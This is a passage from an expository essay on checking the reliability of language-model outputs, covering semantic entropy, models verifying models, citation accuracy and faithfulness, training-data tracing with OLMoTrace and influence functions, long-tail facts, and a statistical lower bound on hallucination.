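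This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For a question asking for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or 67% and 33%. A model with exactly those probabilities has a divergence of zero and an entropy of 0.63. A model that gives Elsa 99% has a divergence of about 0.9 but an entropy of only 0.06, so it would count as more certain under semantic entropy.

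They also prove that no formula based only on p can solve the problem. For any p, the reference might be identical to p, which makes the divergence zero, or it might put all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely, which makes the divergence at least ln K for K possible answers. Any such formula gives the same result in both cases.

Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets. TriviaQA questions have one right answer, while the 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA often have several. They scored each method by how often it correctly ranked two questions by divergence, so guessing would score 0.50.

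| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small neural network trained on the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Most of these results on MAQA are close to guessing. But a model's answers can differ from the reference distribution and still be true. Both models in the *Frozen* example give a true answer every time, and a reader who wants the name of one princess doesn't need the proportions to match. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown models would approach Wikipedia's proportions even with unlimited data.

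The problem remains even if only truth matters. A model that splits its answers evenly between two drugs may have learned that both work, or it may not have learned which one does. Its probabilities look the same either way. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for questions with one right answer, such as the year Kalai graduated, but a poor guide when the user doesn't know how many right answers there are.

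### Models that check other models

A second language model can also label an answer correct or incorrect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

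Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. A more capable checker helped on problems of medium difficulty but did little for the hardest ones. The models in the study are now old, and current ones probably catch more errors, but they also have to check the work of better models.

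A checker is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

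Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 50 of the same questions, and on 30 of those they give the same wrong answer. A user who trusts the first model whenever the second agrees would accept 30 of its 100 errors. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only about ten questions and would agree on three or four of those. These counts are invented, apart from the 60% agreement rate (30 out of 50). Kim and colleagues calculate agreement only over questions that both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also includes questions that only one model gets wrong, which would give 30 out of 150, or 20%, in this example.

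Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because any errors they shared with it counted as correct. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than an independent source.

### The case for checking only the output

Someone could reasonably argue that accuracy checks are enough, because once a reader has confirmed a claim from a good source, the claim's origin no longer matters. The same methods work on the output of any model, including one whose developer discloses nothing. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a long computation, but anyone can multiply them to check the result. Checking tools also need fewer searches than before, down from 107 per answer with SAFE to three with EAVer.

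The most important argument for checking outputs directly is that any signal based on subject coverage or query wording has to be tested by checking outputs. For example, the only way to find out whether models are less reliable on subjects that rarely occur in the training corpus is to check many answers on those subjects for accuracy. If these signals matter only because they predict errors, a person who can look for the errors directly seems to have no use for them.

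This argument is right about any claim that someone can check well and at a reasonable cost. Many claims don't meet that condition.

### Claims that nobody can look up

Public evidence may not exist for some claims a chatbot makes, such as what an unpublished letter said or why a company's board rejected a merger behind closed doors. For other claims, the evidence conflicts. Automatic checkers handle both cases badly. Pavlíček and colleagues cite the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition for fact-checking systems, in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Evidence can also exist but be missing from the collection that a checker searches. Of 99 claims in Pavlíček and colleagues' own study for which annotators had cited web pages, only 39 had all those pages in the archived collection.

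Specialist questions are difficult even when the literature contains the answer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid among them some claims they already knew to be right or wrong. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four in five contained a deliberate error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the errors.

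The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems challenged earlier verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. Some of that gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but the result suggests that experts are better at settling a specific dispute than at checking a claim from scratch. This method doesn't help when neither side can find evidence.

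### What an answer leaves out

The share of supported claims doesn't account for what the answer leaves out. If the chatbot had left out Einstein's Nobel Prize, its answer would have scored 3/3. An answer about a drug could make five true statements, omit a dangerous interaction, and still get a perfect score.

To find an omission, a checker needs to know roughly what the answer should have contained. HAIMEDA has the expert's input to compare against, but its similarity scores still found only 65% of the missing statements, compared with 72% of the false ones. Sigloch and Benzmüller explain that an omitted detail leaves no text to compare, so the program has to infer the gap from a poor match with the source. A person who asks a chatbot an open question usually has no such source, and may be asking because they don't know what a complete answer would include.

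### Too many claims to check

Professional fact-checkers already have more material than they can handle, according to *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim in a research report can take hours to verify, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. At one hour each, 200 claims would take a person 25 working days.

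An automatic checker reduces the number of unsupported claims but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker passes 40% of those 100, roughly as the best systems in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues did. Even if it never rejects a supported claim, it passes 940 claims, of which 40 are unsupported. The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to about 4%, but a reader still can't tell which ones they are.

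Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every claim. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen claims and finds 10 errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 5% and 18%. That may be enough to decide whether to use a system at all, but a doctor still wouldn't know whether the sentence she is about to act on is wrong.

A further signal would be useful if it helped people choose which claims to check. If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and there is time to check 100, checking claims at random will find about ten errors. Choosing them by semantic entropy should find more when each question has a single right answer, and it requires no information about the training corpus. To be useful, a signal based on the corpus, the model's coverage or the wording of the query has to lead to more errors found than semantic entropy with the same 100 checks, or to errors that semantic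 entropy misses.

If no one can find evidence about a claim, the signal would have to give a reason to doubt it, such as a high error rate on similar questions. No one can confirm that doubt directly, so its value depends on how well the signal predicted errors on claims that people could check, and on how similar those claims are to this one.

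## Tracing an output to its sources

A person who asks where a chatbot's sentence came from may want a source that supports it, the training text that contains the same words, or the training text that caused the model to produce it. People call all three provenance, but they can be different documents.

Suppose a chatbot without web search writes, "A short nap after studying improves recall of word lists," and this is true. The best evidence for it is an experiment published after the model's training ended. The words "a short nap after studying" occur once in the training corpus, in a forum post by a student asking whether napping will keep her awake at night. The documents that most increased the sentence's probability are articles about overnight sleep, many of which contain the phrase "improves recall of word lists".

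The paper supports the sentence, which means that it is a source that, if reliable, gives good reason to believe the claim. A source can support a claim whether or not it was in the training corpus. The forum post is a textual match, because the output and the corpus contain the same string of words, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. The articles on overnight sleep have training influence, which is how much a training example changed the probability of this output. Without those articles in its training data, the model might have written something else about naps.

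A student planning her revision needs the source paper. A publisher who suspects copying needs the training text that matches the output, and a developer who wants to know why a model keeps repeating a false claim needs the training documents that influenced that output.

### Whether a cited source supports the claim

Systems that search the web usually attach citations to their answers, and researchers check whether the cited sources support the claims. The standard measure is citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each sentence in the answer needs a citation and, if so, compares the sentence with the cited source. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. If four sentences need a citation, and three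 have a correct one while the fourth has none, recall is 3/4 but precision is 1.

A citation can also fail because the link is dead or the page is about something else. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for these failures separately. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

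| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only clicks on the links would get a much better impression of these reports than they deserve.

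The last column may overstate failures, though. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also attached it to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones could count as failures. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by hand on only 50 to 100 judgements.

Other evaluations give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a test based on 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The systems, tasks and judges all differ, so these figures can't be combined into one error rate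 for AI citations. By all of them, though, a working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim.

More searching may make a model's citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could call its tools before it wrote a report. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble keeping facts from many pages apart. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

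### Where citations get lost

Hirsch and colleagues investigated where citations go wrong inside "deep research" systems, which split the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task and input. In Nvidia's AI-Q, searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with that agent's input and sorted the errors into four types.

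Suppose a researcher's note reads, "The bridge opened in 1932 [3]." If the orchestrator writes 1923, the date is a hallucination. If it writes 1932 but drops the [3], the output is uncited. If it adds the cost of the bridge from source 5 but cites only source 3, the citations are insufficient. If the note itself had no citation, the orchestrator has relied on uncited input.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, and about 31% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator's input supported the sentence, but the report didn't link it completely to its source. These sentences have poor grounding recoverability, in Kelly's term, though they may well have followed the evidence.

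Agents that summarised one page at a time did best. In MS-Agent, another of the systems, such summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62% for AI-Q's searchers, which summarised all the pages for a query together. The agents run on different models, which accounts for some of the gap. The study covers only 20 research questions, and its automatic judge agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Based on the diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes, and citation recall rose by 5%.

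### Correct citations that the model did not use

Suppose a chatbot with retrieval writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites an encyclopedia page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from its parameters and then attached a page that contained the word. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation of document a for statement s as faithful if

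1. the system retrieved a,
2. a supports s, and
3. a had a causal effect on s.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources. Their citations can be correct, but they can't be faithful, because the model didn't use those sources to write the answer. If the model receives the documents before it writes, a faithful citation can look exactly the same as a post-rationalized one, where the model cites a document it didn't rely on.

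The causal effect in this definition comes from a document in the model's input, not from training, so researchers can test for it by changing the input and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. The model then cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. These rates count only the runs in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

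In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

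This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with web passages. Khan and Bhuyan also worked out what the model would cite without the planted words, a control missing from the earlier study. For documents that the model had left uncited, the control rate was zero, so the planting explains the whole effect. The control mattered more for documents that the model had already cited for some other sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer without the planted words, and 79% to 90% of them after planting.

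The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, which is a narrower finding than Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. As an estimate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, their rate could be too low, because a model that answered from its parameters would pass if it kept citing the right page. It could also be too high, because the planted words make another passage look like a second source, so a model that did use the right page could fail.

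Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers, regardless of which passages the agents cited. Two agents moved citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The experiment would probably have missed a change of less than seven percentage points, but it rules out a large improvement for these agents.

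Faithfulness matters mainly for citations the reader doesn't open, because a system that chooses sources by matching words will sometimes cite an article on Heath Ledger and sometimes a Batman cartoon.

### Finding the same words in the training corpus

When a chatbot answers without retrieval, its input contains no source document, but the same wording as its answer may still occur in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that searches for these matches. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose developers have published the training text. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data.

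Reading through that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index built with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. The index is a suffix array. Take a corpus that consists of the seven words "a short nap beats a short walk". A suffix is the text from some word to the end, and there are seven of them. In alphabetical order they are:

1. a short nap beats a short walk
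2. a short walk
3. beats a short walk
4. nap beats a short walk
5. short nap beats a short walk
6. short walk
7. walk

The array stores only each suffix's starting position, here 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6, 7. This order puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as with "a short" in the first two lines. To find a phrase, the software compares it with the middle suffix, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Because each step halves what is left, about 40 comparisons are enough to search trillions of tokens.

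The sorted order also makes the longest match easy to find. Suppose a model writes "a short nap improves recall". This phrase isn't in the corpus, but in alphabetical order it would fall between the first two lines. It shares three words with the first line and two with the second, and no other line can share more than three. So a single search shows that the longest match from this starting point is "a short nap". The software runs this search from every token in the answer, in parallel, and drops any match, such as "short nap", that lies inside a longer one.

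OLMoTrace then turns the matches into a display for the user:

1. It collects the longest matches in the answer. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and can't begin or end inside a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. For each match, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens, and it keeps the matches with the lowest products. Ten tokens with a frequency of 1% each give 10⁻²⁰, while three rare tokens at one in ten million give 10⁻²¹, so the short match would rank higher. An answer of 458 tokens gets 23 matches, or 5% of its length.
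3. It fetches up to ten passages from the training data for each match.
4. It merges matches that overlap and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores how many words a document shares with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the passages took about 4.5 seconds. The service ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage. A language model rated the top document as relevant in 63% of the conversations.

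### What a match shows

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model states that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can look up the web page they came from. If the page is reliable, she has found support for the claim. But she has to judge that herself, because the tool would also match those words in a document that begins "It is a myth that". Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as evidence for the output, citations for it, or causes of it.

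OLMoTrace also misses text that has the same content in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code in which variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on fragments of 7 tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens it did much worse, because each new name broke up the match, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many other programs. Prose has the same problem, so if a model paraphrases the only paper that reports a finding, an exact search may find only stock phrases.

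Matches can also fall in less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to answers in which an OLMo model reasoned about moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision is short, so it could hardly contain many of the matches, but matches in the surrounding text give little help to a user who wants to know where the decision came from.

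If a model without retrieval gives an article's full title, and a search finds that title nowhere in its training data, the model probably put it together from parts. The article may still exist, but the reader has good reason to look it up before citing it.

### Estimating training influence

The most direct way to measure the influence of a training document would be to train the model twice, with and without the document, and compare the probability of the output. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Write z_m for the training document, z_q for the question together with the answer, and L for the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. Then

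change in L(z_q) from adding z_m ≈ −∇L(z_q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on a document moves the parameters against the document's gradient. If the gradients of the document and the answer point in similar directions, this move also lowers the loss on the answer, making the answer more probable. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss rises again after a small step.

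Take a model with only two parameters. The document's gradient is (2, 0) and the answer's is (3, 1). If H has no effect, the estimate is −(2 × 3 + 0 × 1) = −6, so the document makes the answer more probable. With a document gradient of (−2, 0) it would be +6, and the document would make the answer less probable. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, the −6 shrinks to −1.5. (The actual change in loss also depends on how much weight one document has in training, so only the comparison between documents matters here.)

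For a model with 8 billion parameters, every gradient has 8 billion entries, and H has 64 billion billion. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use a series of approximations that they call TrackStar:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

influence of z_m on z_q = G(z_m) · G(z_q) / (‖G(z_m)‖ ‖G(z_q)‖)

V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection, which shortens the list from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R is an estimate of the Hessian for the shortened lists, adjusted to give less weight to whatever all questions of the same form have in common. The last step divides by the magnitudes of the two lists, because long documents tend to have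 large gradients and would otherwise appear influential for every question.

Chang and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. The shortened gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per gradient, OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes, and someone would first have to compute a gradient for each document.

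Methods that work on small collections can also fail on large ones. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name and tested it on fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Chang and colleagues later scored such methods by how high they rank a sentence that contains the fact, with 1 as the best possible score. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 candidates per question, but 0.001 when choosing from 19.6 million.

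### Influential documents often do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, and with Gecko, which compares texts by converting them to vectors. Each method picked ten passages from the training corpus for each of 5,415 facts, and another model checked whether any of the passages stated the fact. The researchers measured each passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

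| Method | Facts with a passage among the ten that states the fact | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word matching was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

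Some influential passages may have given the model only indirect clues to the answer. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa". TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California, so the model may have predicted the city from the Ethiopian first name. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely answer. Some results were noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an announcement for a comics podcast.

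A reader could find a source confirming that "Addis Ababa" was correct. Only the influential passages suggest that the model may have been guessing, and a similar guess about another Alemayehu could easily be wrong. Tracing can also reveal errors in an answer key. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers marked as wrong, 28.5% had an influential passage that supported them. For instance, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the key had "comedian".

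The measurements have a weakness that Chang and colleagues partly acknowledge. One extra training step shows how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first processed it. If the model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, further passages about Munich have little effect at the end, and TrackStar may rank something less relevant above them. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it ranked a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra first.

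The gap between influence and support also narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. The largest model in the study answered only 32.4% of the full set of factual questions correctly, so it must have guessed often. Current models are far larger and may depend more on documents that state the fact, but this study can't show how far the trend continues.

### Training a model to name its own sources

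Developers could also try to build the link between outputs and sources into the model. Liu and colleagues mention 2024 work in which Khalifa and colleagues trained language models to cite documents from their own pretraining data. One way is to attach an identifier to each document during pretraining, then fine-tune the model on questions whose answers include the identifier of a supporting document. When the model answers from its parameters, it also generates an identifier, and the reader can open that document.

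This counts against Kelly's claim that compression preserves the form of citing but loses its function. If the identifiers lead to supporting documents more often than chance, the parameters have kept a usable link between particular claims and particular texts. But the model still generates the identifier token by token, and it could cite a document that fits the answer but didn't contribute to it, just as a system with retrieval can cite a passage it didn't use. A reader can open the document to check whether it supports the answer, but only an influence estimate or retraining could show whether it contributed. The approach also requires changes to training, so it can't help with existing models. Liu and colleagues note that nobody had scaled it to corpora of trillions of tokens.

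### Whether an output has an accountable source

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that nobody can trace a trained system's outputs to an accountable source, although they can do so for a designed system or a human reasoner. Kelly calls this a structural feature that better documentation or audit trails could not change.

Better documentation makes it possible to trace some outputs to specific documents. Liu and colleagues needed the published training data to build OLMoTrace, which lets a user get from a generated sentence about the Space Needle to a web page with the same words, and sometimes to the page's author. For about half of the facts that Chang and colleagues tested, the ten passages that TrackStar ranked as most influential included one that states the fact. Such a passage supports the output and probably helped to cause it.

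Kelly's comparison with designed systems, however, is about decisions. If a tax program calculates the wrong allowance, an investigator can in principle find the faulty rule and the person who wrote it. Nobody chose the value of any parameter in a language model. Textual matches and influence estimates lead to the people who wrote training documents, but none of them decided what the model should say about Cadillac.

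Even so, a developer who kept the training data, the code, the order of the batches and the random settings could in principle rerun the training and follow every change to every parameter. That causal record would be more complete than any account a historian could give of how she came to believe a date, so it's misleading to describe the difference as a lack of traceability. But the record would be far too large for anyone to use as an explanation, and it wouldn't include a person weighing the evidence for the sentence. Kelly's argument requires that judgement, and no tracing method can supply it.

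*Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* sets a different target, a recoverable relation between an output and the evidence it came from. None of the three relations is enough by itself. A supporting paper may have had no part in producing the output, a matching post may contain no evidence, and an influential document may be about someone else with the same first name. Kelly needs a document that both supports the claim and helped produce the output. Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation to meet both conditions. With retrieval, a tester can check support by opening the document, and influence by altering it to see whether the answer changes. Without retrieval, the tester has to combine a check for support with an estimate of influence. Estimating influence takes a lot of computation and sometimes picks out an irrelevant document, such as a comics podcast.

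Tracing a false output to its source doesn't correct the model. Suppose a reader traces a false sentence to the web page the model learned it from, and the page's author corrects the page. A historian who had relied on the page could then correct her own book, but the model's parameters stay the same, and it may give the next reader the same false sentence.

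## How the distribution of the training corpus bears on reliability

Estimating how much one document influenced one answer takes a lot of computation. Counting how often a fact or phrase occurs in the training text is much easier, and a reader might take a low count as a warning even if nobody can say which document the answer came from. The corpus distribution, which is how often facts, phrases, topics and tasks occur in that text, is very uneven. Some facts occur in millions of documents, while a great many occur in only one or two. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail.

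### Why rare facts are harder to learn

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus mention that Dante was born in Florence, and one document mentions that a minor poet was born in Siena. Each time training reaches a sentence about Dante's birthplace, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "Florence" more probable. This happens only once for the minor poet, and training on billions of other sentences then adjusts the same parameters in other ways. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models lose rare knowledge, both during training and when they answer.

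A model also has limited room to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no choices distinguish 512 years. A better architecture can't reduce this if nothing else in the text implies the year. The paper also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data, so repetition matters as well as model size.

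In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. They used software to count the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

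Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. To test directly whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues picked 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the matching documents (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions with few documents, so the deletion made little difference there.

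The counts of matching documents are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of these documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But the counts were similar across five separately collected corpora, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a public corpus might serve as a rough substitute for one that a developer keeps secret.

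A bigger obstacle to using these counts for verification is that Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that contain the *right* answer, which a person checking a chatbot doesn't have. That person can count documents that mention Dante, or documents that mention both Dante and the city the chatbot named. Counting only the entity in the question predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose entity and answer occurred together fewer than five times, where a warning would be most useful.

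### Whether newer models still have the problem

Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the results of BLOOM, a 2022 model, that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a subject's popularity still affects their accuracy. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5's long answers had factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones.

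*Beyond Questions* (2026) gives a more complicated result for GPT-5.4. It sampled 200 entities from each of three levels, based on how many statements Wikidata has about them. It measured recall, the share of the known facts that the model produced, and precision, the share of the model's statements that were correct.

| Popularity of the entity | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.69 |
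| Middle | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| High | 0.47 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.4 produced more of the known facts about popular entities, but a slightly larger share of what it wrote about them was wrong. This may be because a model writes more about a familiar entity and so includes obscure details, such as the name of a famous person's schoolteacher. Precision matters most to someone checking an answer, so popularity would have been a misleading sign of reliability here.

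Rare facts may also be stored in a model but hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they didn't write out intermediate reasoning.

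Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. The comparison between popular and rare facts doesn't have this problem. The strongest models encoded popular facts only a few percentage points more often than rare ones, but the difference in recall was often more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

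All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so few of them can be as rare as the minor poet's birthplace. Li's 1,400 questions cover rarer facts, down to those about researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably give such a researcher's field and name one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not answer measurably more of Li's questions than older ones of the same size. However, Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the relation between size and accuracy look more consistent than it is.

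### Facts that occur once

The monofact rate estimates how much a corpus leaves out. It is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training statements, divided by the number of statements.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements, and 180 of them each give a fact that no other statement gives. The monofact rate is 180/1,000, or 18%. If the other 820 statements repeat 200 facts between them, then 180 of the 380 distinct facts, or 47%, occur only once. The monofact rate is still 18% because it is a share of statements, not of distinct facts.

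If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is an 18% chance that the remaining 999 lack its fact, because 180 of the statements give a fact that appears only once. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so it has about an 18% chance of giving a fact that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n statements, and is on the order of three percentage points here.

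*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a model generates falsehoods. If 18% of new statements contain facts absent from the training data, a well-calibrated model must put about 18% of its probability on statements outside that data. The training data doesn't show which of those are true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For example, for each true statement about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, there are thousands of false ones. Nearly all of that 18% therefore goes to falsehoods.

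With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where s sets how far falsehoods outnumber truths, with at least e^s of them for each truth. Take δ = 0.01 and a million falsehoods for each truth. For 1,000 statements the last term is about 0.20, so the limit falls below zero and gives no information. For a million statements with the same monofact rate, the last two terms together come to less than 0.01, and a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 17% of the time. With miscalibration of 0.10, the limit drops to about 7%.

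### What the bound requires

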